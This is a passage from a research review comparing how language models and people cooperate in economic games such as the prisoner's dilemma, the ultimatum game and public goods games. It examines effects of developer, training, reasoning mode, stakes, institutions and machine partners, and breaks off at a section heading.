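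The strongest evidence that a model's developer affects how often it cooperates comes from Anthropic. Its four frontier models cooperated 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of the time, while the five frontier models from OpenAI and Google all cooperated less than 57 per cent of the time. Each model played only once in each combination of game and partner, so a single estimate can be off by seven or eight points, but an error that size would not close the gap. Anthropic's models also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other companies' models when explaining their moves.

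Affonso proposes that all the companies train on similar mathematical and logical writing, which produces similar strategic skill, but differ in how they train models to behave well. Anthropic trains its models against a written set of principles, and Affonso suggests that this has a stronger and more consistent effect than other companies' reliance on human ratings. Affonso infers this from the results and acknowledges that the data cannot identify the cause. The companies also use different texts and different tasks in reinforcement learning. Separating these influences would take experiments that change one part of a model's training at a time.

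### The last round

In the tenth and final round, three of Anthropic's four frontier models still cooperated 56 to 59 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1 per cent in round nine to zero in round ten, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent. Affonso interprets these results as a sign that the Anthropic models treat cooperation as an end in itself, while the Gemini 3 models use it to build a reputation that they exploit when the game is about to end.

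Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games against many different partners, which gives Affonso's average of 57 per cent. Some of those partners always defect, and Opus 4.6 hardly ever cooperates just after a defection. It must therefore have cooperated with most of the partners that were still cooperating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32.2 per cent, so the pattern doesn't hold even for all of Anthropic's large models.

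De Melo and colleagues found the same split with better control over the partners. Against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last of the 20 rounds and GPT-5.2 always defected. Their overall cooperation rates differed by only 2.3 points, so those rates would not have predicted this difference. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners that had a good reputation, and it cooperated more with those that had a bad reputation if their faces had shown friendly reactions.

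Gemini's final-round behaviour differed between the two experiments. Affonso's Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in a final round, while Gemini 3 in the newer experiment cooperated in that round whenever its partner had a good reputation. The experiments used different partners, payoffs and instructions, and possibly different models. It would therefore be risky to assume that Gemini defects in the last round outside Affonso's games.

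People rarely go to either extreme. Models with no memory of earlier games should be compared with beginners. In the experiments that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed, 10 to 37 per cent of beginners cooperated in the last round. Most of Anthropic's frontier models were well above this range, and Gemini 3 Pro was below it. When Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, it did not change its play in the final round, which suggests that it was not reasoning about the end of the game.

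Affonso notes a less flattering explanation for the Anthropic models: they may not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. Cooperation in the last round fits both explanations. Asking the model, before its last move, whether its partner can still respond could help distinguish them. A model that answers correctly and then cooperates has not overlooked the end of the game, although it might still be copying how decent people behave in stories.

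### A model that resembles people

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, compared three small open models with people across a range of games. The people were more than five hundred visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who played in 2014. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points and mutual defection 5. The payoff for cooperating alone varied from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 15, which gives 121 games. Only 25 are prisoner's dilemmas. In others, cooperating is the best move whatever the partner does, or the best move depends on what the partner does.

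Each model played each one-round game 20 times, which gave a grid of 121 cooperation rates per model to compare with the human grid. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used two measures of fit. The mean squared difference is the squared gap between the model's rate and the human rate, averaged over the games. Lower is better, and the square root gives a typical error in percentage points. The correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates rise and fall together, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that cooperated exactly 20 percentage points less often than people in every game would have a correlation of 1 and a typical error of 20 points.

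| | Average rate | Mean squared difference | Typical error | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.031 | 18 points | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 0.065 | 25 points | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.091 | 30 points | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.096 | 31 points | 0.78 |

Llama was closest to people on both measures. Qwen was closer to the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93, than to people. The equilibrium itself has a correlation of 0.78 with human behaviour, because people tend to cooperate more in the games where theory predicts more cooperation. A correlation of 0.8 with human behaviour is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything specifically human.

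Llama's typical error also needs a benchmark. The simplest is to guess the human average, 48 per cent, for every game. Cera Palatsi and colleagues do not give the error for that guess, but their other figures allow an estimate. For any two sets of rates,

mean squared difference = (difference between the averages)² + *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂,

where *r* is the correlation and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much each set varies from game to game. For the Nash equilibrium, the payoffs imply a standard deviation of about 0.44. Putting this into the formula with the equilibrium's row of the table gives about 0.2 for people. (The equation has a second solution, near 0.48, but Qwen's figures rule it out.) Guessing 48 per cent every time would therefore have a mean squared difference of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, allowing for rounding, or a typical error of 20 to 23 points.

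Llama's error of 18 points is only a little smaller than the error from guessing the human average of 48 per cent, though that guess has an unfair advantage because a forecaster would not know the average in advance. Llama's high correlation means that it ranks the games much as people do, but its cooperation rates vary about one and a half times as much. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe its choices as closer to all-or-nothing. Llama therefore matches people's response pattern in these games fairly well and their rates less well.

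The fit also depended on how the researchers prompted Llama and filtered its replies. When they asked for a one-word answer, Llama cooperated almost at random. They then rewrote the instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and used Qwen to reject replies with faulty logic, making Llama replay most of those games until it gave a valid answer. They chose the wording that produced the most cooperation in games where cooperating is plainly sensible. People also cooperate most in those games, so this choice probably improved the match, although the researchers did not tune the wording directly to the human results. The result therefore applies to Llama with this particular prompt and filter, and an agent in practical use will seldom have another model discarding its bad decisions.

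Cera Palatsi and colleagues point out that all three models were trained on similar collections of internet text but behaved very differently. A forecaster who predicted human-like choices for all three would have done well only with Llama, and could not have known that in advance. The researchers suggest that Qwen's training data may have included more game theory, or that Qwen may be better at working out the best move, but they did not test either explanation.

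A model that behaves like people in one setting may not do so in another. Bin Tareaf's tests included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in the same sizes as in the Barcelona games, playing ten rounds against copies of themselves. Llama, which had behaved like people in the Barcelona games, cooperated 94 per cent of the time. Qwen, which had been nearest the Nash equilibrium there, cooperated in every round, although the equilibrium in Bin Tareaf's game is never to cooperate.

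Cera Palatsi and colleagues also used Llama to make predictions about people. They extended the payoffs for cooperating alone and defecting alone to every whole number from 0 to 20, which added 320 games that nobody had played, and registered the design for a future human experiment. In a game where a lone cooperator earns 12 points and a lone defector 18, 47 per cent of players cooperate at equilibrium. Llama's choices follow a simpler pattern. It cooperates often when cooperating alone pays at least as much as defecting alone, and rarely when defecting alone pays more than mutual cooperation. That pattern implies a low rate of cooperation in this game. If people follow it too, researchers could use Llama to explore games cheaply before recruiting participants. They would still have to test Qwen or Mistral separately to know how either would play.

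## Do the conditions that move people also move the models?

Developers may test an agent in one game against one kind of partner, but in use it will meet other partners, longer deals and larger sums. Human data can predict its behaviour in these new conditions only if the agent responds to them as people would, in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is much harder than matching the human cooperation rate in a single game.

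A model can change its behaviour in the same direction as people without having learned to do so from them. For example, a player who cares only about points also cooperates more when a partner can retaliate. Predictions from human data and game theory often match. They are more likely to differ for conditions that leave the points unchanged, such as whether the partner is a person or a machine.

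### Fixed and changing partners

Gao and Raffo compared their models with people who cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. The human figures come from a Brussels experiment reported in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, 92 people played 100 rounds with one partner and 96 played with a new partner each round, and nobody knew how long the game would last. Of the people with fixed partners, 30 mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mostly experienced mutual defection, and 32 experienced a mixture. When partners changed, mutual defection was the most common outcome.

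The same change barely affected most of Gao and Raffo's five small open models. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon's rate stayed above 87 per cent. Gemma's rate fell the most, from 93 to 88 per cent, while the rate for people fell by nearly 28 points. Llama 3.1 and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed.

Gao and Raffo played only one game per model in each condition and ran no statistical tests. The prompt that cast each model as a human also told it to choose only to maximise its points. The two conditions differed in the opponent's memory as well as the partner's identity. When partners changed, the model being tested could remember earlier rounds but its opponent could not, whereas everyone in the Brussels experiment could.

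The models' scores suggest that this mattered. With the payoffs in this game (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 and 0 otherwise), a player's average score per round is

1 − own cooperation rate + 3 × partner's cooperation rate.

Phi Mini cooperated 28 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and scored 1.77 points a round. With changing partners it cooperated 50 per cent of the time and scored 2.48. These scores imply that its partners cooperated about 35 per cent of the time in the first case and 66 per cent in the second. Phi Mini may therefore have cooperated more with changing partners only because they cooperated more with it.

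An older experiment, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024), tested fixed neighbours instead of fixed pairs. It arranged copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a ring, following an earlier experiment with people. Each round, a player made one choice that applied to all of its neighbours. A player who cooperated gave up points for each neighbour (the cost), and each neighbour received a larger number of points (the benefit). People sustained cooperation when the ratio of benefit to cost was greater than the number of neighbours, for example a ratio of 6 with two neighbours, but not when the payoffs were the same and their partners changed at random.

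GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in groups of 25, regardless of the ratio or the number of neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than with fixed neighbours, the reverse of what people did. Both models are long out of date, and each result is an average of only five runs.

Fixed neighbours do not always lead people to cooperate either. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network, and cooperation was only about 20 per cent. A forecaster would need to know the payoffs and the number of neighbours to predict even the human result.

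### The chance of another round

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) reran Dal Bó's 2005 experiment on six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In the original, people cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27 per cent when the chance was one half, and 38 per cent when it was three quarters. A game with a three-quarters chance of continuing lasts four rounds on average, but people cooperated only 21 per cent of the time when they knew the game would last exactly four rounds, so cooperation depended on uncertainty about the end as well as on the game's length.

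The models also cooperated more when there might be another round. But they applied this rule more rigidly than people did and reacted less to changes in the game. Some older models reacted little or not at all. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes an experiment in which two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates that hardly depended on the chance of another round or on the reward for cooperating. It also cites evidence that GPT-4 ignored the chance of another round.

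Newer models showed the same insensitivity in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which varied the chance of another round in a prisoner's dilemma from 70 to 90 per cent. This is limited evidence that models differ from people, because people might not respond much over that range either. The test paid each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection; if only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator 0. With these payoffs, cooperating becomes the better choice for a player unsure of their partner once the chance of another round exceeds two thirds, and all the tested values were above that. The learning model that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder fitted to human play predicts that beginners' opening cooperation would rise only from about 44 to 51 per cent over the tested range. A test that included chances below one half, where cooperation cannot be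 an equilibrium, would be much more informative.

Results like these also depend on what the prompt contains. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) examined a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time. The first version of the manuscript described a hidden game length with a known maximum of 15 rounds, which would make constant defection the only equilibrium. But the maximum was not in the prompt, so the models had no known last round to reason back from, and their cooperation did not contradict the theory.

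Partners can also change their behaviour during a game. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that models adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma switched strategy. Zheng and colleagues found less consistent adaptation in rock-paper-scissors, where models beat one simple program but lost to another. The first program repeated a winning move, and after a loss it switched to the move that would have beaten its last one. Models beat it by an average of 4.5 wins, and people beat it by 2.0. The second program repeated a losing move, and after a win it switched to the move that its last one would have beaten. People beat this program by 6.4 wins, but models lost to it by 6.4.

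### Larger stakes

Andersen and others ran an ultimatum game in villages in north-east India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes grew, proposers offered a smaller share of the money and responders became less likely to refuse low offers. Earning money beforehand made little difference to proposers' offers.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten language models the same instructions, plus a short introduction and closing sentence. They added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. The prompt also set the model's previous earnings at either zero or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times for each of the 20 combinations of stake, game and previous earnings.

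Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily reduced its ultimatum offers as the stakes rose, and its offers were much lower than people's throughout. The other nine models' offers stayed roughly level or moved up and down. A statistical analysis found that higher stakes shifted most models' offers in the same direction as people's, but usually by less. Most models also offered less when they had previous earnings, but people did not. Four models were always more generous than people, two were always less generous, and four were more generous only at some stakes.

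Whether the recipient can refuse an offer is a more basic condition than the size of the stake. Human proposers usually offer more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, than in the dictator game, where the recipient can't. They do this partly because they fear refusal, so even a selfish player would offer more. Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did, while the later GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not, so the test doesn't simply measure general ability.

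DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came closest to the selfish player in economics textbooks. It nearly always gave nothing in the dictator game, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. Its written reasoning discussed how little it could offer without being refused.

The villagers could win several months' wages, whereas the models could win nothing and only responded to a number in a prompt. The comparison might be closer if people were also asked to imagine the sums, although the villagers' real choices are a better guide to how people behave when money matters. An agent that controls a budget has something more like a real stake, but its training may not make a large loss matter more to it than a small one.

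### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Institutions had much larger effects than stakes in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played every possible match-up in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers prompted every model to maximise its own points.

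The models almost always defected when they played the games once without any institution. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in one of four ways.

- **Repetition:** the same players met again with an 80 per cent chance after each round.
- **Reputation:** partners changed every round, but each player could see the new partner's recent record. A second version also showed how that partner's former partners had behaved, and so on.
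- **Mediation:** players could let a mediator choose for them, knowing its rules in advance.
- **Contracts:** players could agree to pay each other depending on what each of them did.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. A simple contract for the prisoner's dilemma makes a lone defector give the other player more than one point. With a transfer of two points, the defector gets 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. A simple mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for a player who uses it alone. A player whose partner uses this mediator gets 2 by using it too and at most 1 by not using it.

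In the table, 0 is the score if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Institution | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with wider history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
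| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four institutions. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some were easier for the models to understand than others. A contract states how the incentives have changed, while under a reputation system the agent has to infer what a partner's record means. Tewolde also stresses that the ranking applies only to these versions of the institutions, and that the reputation systems gave players no way to agree on a norm for judging one another.

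No people played these games under the same rules, so the ranking cannot be compared directly with a human one, though a rough comparison is possible for repetition. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round games, and did so 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner in Brussels. The models went from almost no cooperation in single-round games to a score of 0.59 in repeated ones. They moved in the same direction as people but much further, because they started much lower. A forecaster who added the human increase to the models' single-round rate would have greatly underestimated how much they cooperated in repeated games.

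The score fell by nearly half when partners changed, even though players could see each other's records. Human cooperation in Brussels also fell by about half. The small models that Gao and Raffo tested behaved very differently, but the newer models were more capable, played different games and had no instruction to act as humans. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify which of these mattered.

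The models responded to reputation in a surprising way, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. Timing may partly explain this, since partners without a record appear at the start, before any cooperation has broken down. Tewolde and colleagues also cite a human experiment in which people tended to give more when a third person, rather than the original giver, would benefit. But that experiment studied people passing on help they had received, not people checking a stranger's record.

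Contracts also produced unequal results, despite their high scores. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. An institution can therefore raise the total while letting some agents profit at the expense of others.

Talking also has a large effect on people. According to Anwar and Georgalos, an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler found that a chat before a repeated prisoner's dilemma raised human cooperation by 53 percentage points. Between models, talking can have the opposite effect. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish personalities cooperated at least 88 per cent of the time in the last round when they could exchange only numbers, but 18 per cent of the time when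 they could write to each other in ordinary language. Ordinary language also reduced Mistral Large's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so a forecast based on the human result would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

### When the partner is a machine

Nearly all the human data described so far come from people playing with other people. In many experiments, people cooperated less with a partner they knew to be a machine. Researchers call this the machine penalty.

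*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each person played one round of either the prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. The machine partners cooperated with the same probability as the human players in the same role.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Americans cooperated 49 per cent of the time with people and 36 per cent with machines. The trust game gave clearer evidence because the second player knew that the first had already cooperated. The second player could split 140 points equally or take 100 and leave the partner with nothing. With a person, 75 per cent of Americans chose the equal split, but only 34 per cent did with a machine. The Americans had expected machines to cooperate about as often as people, so self-protection alone does not explain the difference. They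 also reported feeling bad about exploiting people but not machines.

The Japanese participants treated the two kinds of partner much more alike. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma were 41 and 42 per cent. In the trust game, 66 per cent shared equally with a person and 56 per cent with a machine, a difference that could be due to chance. Distrust may matter more in other settings. The participants in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) did expect less cooperation from AI, and they cooperated with it 49 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent with people.

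The penalty can disappear when people can talk to the machine. In the laboratory experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80 per cent chance that a game would continue after each round. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent when they chatted before the game, and 85 per cent when they chatted before every round. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 points less than those who did so with GPT-5.2, although the gap had largely disappeared by the last three games. The experiment had no group of people playing each other without chat, so it cannot show how large the penalty would have been without it.

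People's strategies also depended on the partner. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a human was tit for tat, used by about 40 per cent of players. Against GPT-5.2, it was unconditional cooperation, also used by about 40 per cent, and nobody appeared to use tit for tat. But defections were so rare that it is hard to tell the two strategies apart. GPT-5.2 itself played much like tit for tat, and it punished defection for longer than people did.

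Friendliness alone does not remove the machine penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people exchange messages with a new partner before each round. Some partners were language-model agents with cooperative, selfish or fair personalities. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, but people cooperated less with them than with other people. Only the fair agents, which gave slightly more weight to their own interests and sometimes broke promises, got as much cooperation as human partners did. Players who would never meet a partner again could exploit its kindness without risking retaliation, whereas GPT-5.2 could retaliate against the players in the other experiment.

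People may also pay little attention to the label when they see only a group's overall behaviour. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour predicted people's contributions to a common pot, but the partner's label did not. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the machine penalty as a recurring finding, but concludes that adding machines does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

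This makes it harder to choose human data for predicting how one machine will treat another. The American results alone give two possible baselines for a prisoner's dilemma, 49 per cent and 36 per cent. A language model might copy how people treat each other or how they treat machines. If it copies how they treat machines, it might learn different habits from Japanese text than from American text.

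There are no human data on playing against an exact copy of oneself. If an agent expects its partner to make the same choice as itself with probability *s*, the payoffs in the first section's table give it an expected 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from defecting. On this reasoning, it should cooperate when *s* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Critics object that one player's choice does not cause the other's.

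Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models behave when told that they are playing against themselves. GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. In each of 20 rounds, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers told each model that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or, falsely, the same model. They also told some models to maximise their own points and others to put the common good first.

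The table shows how many more points per round each model gave, on average, when it was told it was playing itself. In these games, both players had the same kind of instruction.

| Model | Selfish, first wording | Selfish, reworded | Common good, first wording | Common good, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.0 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |
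| Qwen3 | +2.6 | −0.6 | −2.8 | −0.1 |

With the first wording, telling models that their opponent was a copy made those with selfish instructions more generous and those with cooperative instructions less generous. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompt, stopped reminding the models of the rules and the opponent before each round, and no longer asked them to explain their choices. Most of the effect disappeared, and some of it reversed. The reminders may have mattered, since Sonnet 4's output in one game mentioned a seventh reminder and described the reminders as increasingly stressing competition. When both models had neutral instructions, the effect was never more than about half a point with either wording.

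Long and Teplica then had four real copies of each model play together. Copies of Sonnet 4 that had been told to put the common good first gave up to 2.5 points more in a round when they knew they were playing themselves, the opposite of the effect in the two-player games. Tewolde reports a more consistent result from later experiments, in which models generally cooperated more when told that their partner was more similar to them. But they responded about as much to arbitrary similarity scores as to scores from a meaningful comparison, whereas an agent that reasoned carefully about copies would ignore the arbitrary ones.

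### Wording and familiar games

To get human-like behaviour, researchers often ask a model to act like a person. Polachek and colleagues tested this by adding that instruction to the ultimatum game in a single sentence. It raised the offers of seven of the ten models. Many of them already offered more than people did, so the instruction moved those models further from the human results.

Assigned personalities have uneven effects too. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents given a selfish personality mostly defected, and those given a cooperative one always cooperated. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Mistral Large followed its assigned personality closely in single games but less so in repeated ones. DeepSeek-V3 often cooperated even with a selfish personality. A company that tells its agent to be "tough but fair" can't assume this instruction will have the same effect on a different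 model, or on the same model in a longer deal.

A model may also recognise a famous game and repeat what textbooks recommend. Han and colleagues named the prisoner's dilemma in their prompt, while Gao and Raffo disguised it as a choice between blue and yellow. Most models given the disguised version still cooperated more than people did. But Gao and Raffo did not also test a named version, so their results can't show what the disguise changed. Affonso described the payoffs in sentences instead of a grid, because earlier work had found that a grid's format can distort models' choices.

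Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect it may be over-represented in training text. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, even when they would probably meet the same partners again. If familiarity explains the difference, results from the prisoner's dilemma overstate how well models cooperate in less famous situations. But the other two games are also harder, since the public goods game has three players and the traveller's dilemma requires several steps of reasoning.

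A test can separate recognition from reasoning by keeping the familiar story but changing the payoffs so that cooperating is always better. A model that only recognises the story will still defect. The three newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested always cooperated in a game with such payoffs, so they were evidently responding to the payoffs. The reverse test would keep the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma but present them as an ordinary business problem, such as two suppliers deciding whether to honour a delivery date, with no points or named game. The cover stories that Akata and colleagues gave GPT-4 don't meet this standard because they still listed the payoffs explicitly, whereas a purchasing agent would have to work them out for itself.

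## Experiments that change a language model's training

Comparing two versions of one model shows the effect of training more clearly than comparing models from different companies. If both versions learned from the same human text and only one went through a later training stage, any difference in their choices probably comes from that stage. Few published comparisons isolate a single stage this well.

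### Predicting people before and after further training

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and a further-trained version from the same organisation. The further-trained versions had typically learned from both example answers and ratings, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

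The researchers gave each model the rules of a game and the record so far, then measured how much probability it assigned to a real person's next choice. The 10,050 choices came from people who bargained over a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to believe a seller, or played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. All their opponents were language models, but the participants did not know this for certain.

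Base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The comparisons excluded pairs where neither model predicted well or one gave too little probability to the permitted answers. When both versions received identical prompts, base models still did better about five times as often as the other versions.

The score was the correlation between a model's predictions and people's choices, which measures the pattern of responses but not the overall rate of cooperation. The base models' higher scores therefore suggest that they can predict how people react to events, but not that they can accurately predict how often people cooperate.

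The advantage also disappeared when there was no history to react to. The table gives the number of pairs in which each version predicted better.

| Choices | Base model better | Further-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Haggling, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Haggling, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Believing a seller, first round | 23 | 30 |
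| Believing a seller, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Single-round games with two options each | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that further training moves models from what people do towards what people approve of. But they use "normative" to mean both conduct that raters like and the solutions of game theory. These conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, where raters will probably prefer cooperation but the Nash equilibrium is to defect. The paper's direct evidence concerns game theory. In the single-round games, the further-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. People's own choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it, so on this measure further training brought the models closer to people.

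The win counts do not show whether the further-trained models predicted too much kindness in the longer games. These models may also have lost because base models, which are trained only to continue text, are better at predicting another refusal after several in a row. People tend to repeat their choices, and the record of a game includes the person's own earlier ones. Hiding those choices while leaving the partner's visible would test this explanation.

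The result is mildly discouraging for forecasters, because some knowledge of how people retaliate and forgive seems easier to find in a base model than in the further-trained model that a company would use. The models in this study also predicted choices but never had to make their own, and a model that can predict retaliation will not necessarily retaliate.

### Ordinary and reasoning models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared five pairs of models, with one model in each pair reasoning at length before answering. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has 100 points and can keep them or give them all to the other player, who receives double. In the public goods game, four players each have 100 points and can keep them or put them in a pot that is doubled and split equally, so each contributor gets back 50 of their own 100 points.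 Each game lasted one round, but the prompt described future interaction as uncertain, so it differed slightly from a standard one-shot game.

The experiments also measured punishment. In one game, the model gave its partner 50 points and the partner kept everything. The model could then give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In another, the model could give up 6 points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated or punished, with the ordinary version first and the reasoning version second.

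| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Punished own partner | Punished for a third player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 13, 4 | 98, 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 100, 74 | 100, 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 90, 79 | 95, 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 92, 74 | 97, 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 100, 0 | 64, 0 | 96, 57 | 100, 59 |

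The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, and also gave less in a dictator game. The size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning. A forecaster who knew only that a model reasons could not have predicted whether its cooperation rate would be 96 per cent or zero. All five reasoning versions punished their own partners less often, but two punished slightly more on a third player's behalf.

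The pairs also differ in how well they match. Claude 3.7 and Qwen3-30B are each one model with a reasoning mode that the user can switch on or off. The other pairs are separately released models. Because the models in each of these pairs were released close together, Li and Shirado assume that they share most of their earlier training. GPT-4o and o1 came out seven months apart, and outsiders cannot check what else OpenAI changed between them.

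Either the reasoning itself or the reward training that teaches models to reason could lower cooperation. Li and Shirado's first experiment helps separate these explanations because it changed only the prompt, not the model. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of public goods games when it answered directly, and in 33 per cent when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first. When asked to reflect on its answer and respond again, it contributed in about 41 per cent.

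Cooperation started at 96 per cent, so almost any disturbance would lower it. A model that became confused and answered at random would cooperate about 50 per cent of the time, so confusion alone could account for most of the effect of reflection. The model may also take the instruction to respond again as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Confusion is a poor explanation for the result with 15 steps, because a model answering at random 100 times would have less than a one in a thousand chance of cooperating 33 times or fewer.

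Written reasoning can thus lower cooperation without any change in the model. Qwen3-30B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma also fell from 100 per cent to zero when its reasoning mode was switched on. Reasoning does not always have this effect, and Claude 3.7 is an exception. I think writing out the problem can lead a model to arguments against cooperating, and training affects which arguments it produces. A proper test would compare a model's cooperation before and after reward training, with the same amount of written reasoning each time. Researchers could run this test on Olmo 3, whose developers have published models from each stage of training.

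A reward for correct answers favours neither cooperation nor defection, so the drop in cooperation needs another explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Shirado suggest that the ordinary models' generosity comes from training on human ratings. They trace the reasoning models' greed to techniques first developed to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This second explanation seems weak to me, because a technique's original use doesn't affect what a model learns from mathematics problems. A simpler possibility is that a model trained to find the one correct answer treats the game as an exam question and gives the textbook answer, which is to defect. If so, cooperation should recover when the same payoffs are presented as an ordinary business decision.

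Li and Shirado's paper takes its title from a study by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in which people who decided quickly cooperated more than people who took their time. Later experiments on people have had mixed results, as Li and Shirado acknowledge, so it is uncertain whether models resemble people in this way. Even if they do, a habit of quick generosity that models learned from raters would not be a copy of human intuition.

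These models date from 2024 and 2025. The three newer reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated more than half the time in repeated games. Repeating the experiment on current models would also be harder. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Turning off such a model's written reasoning therefore no longer ensures that it answers without reasoning through the problem.

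### When players can reward and punish

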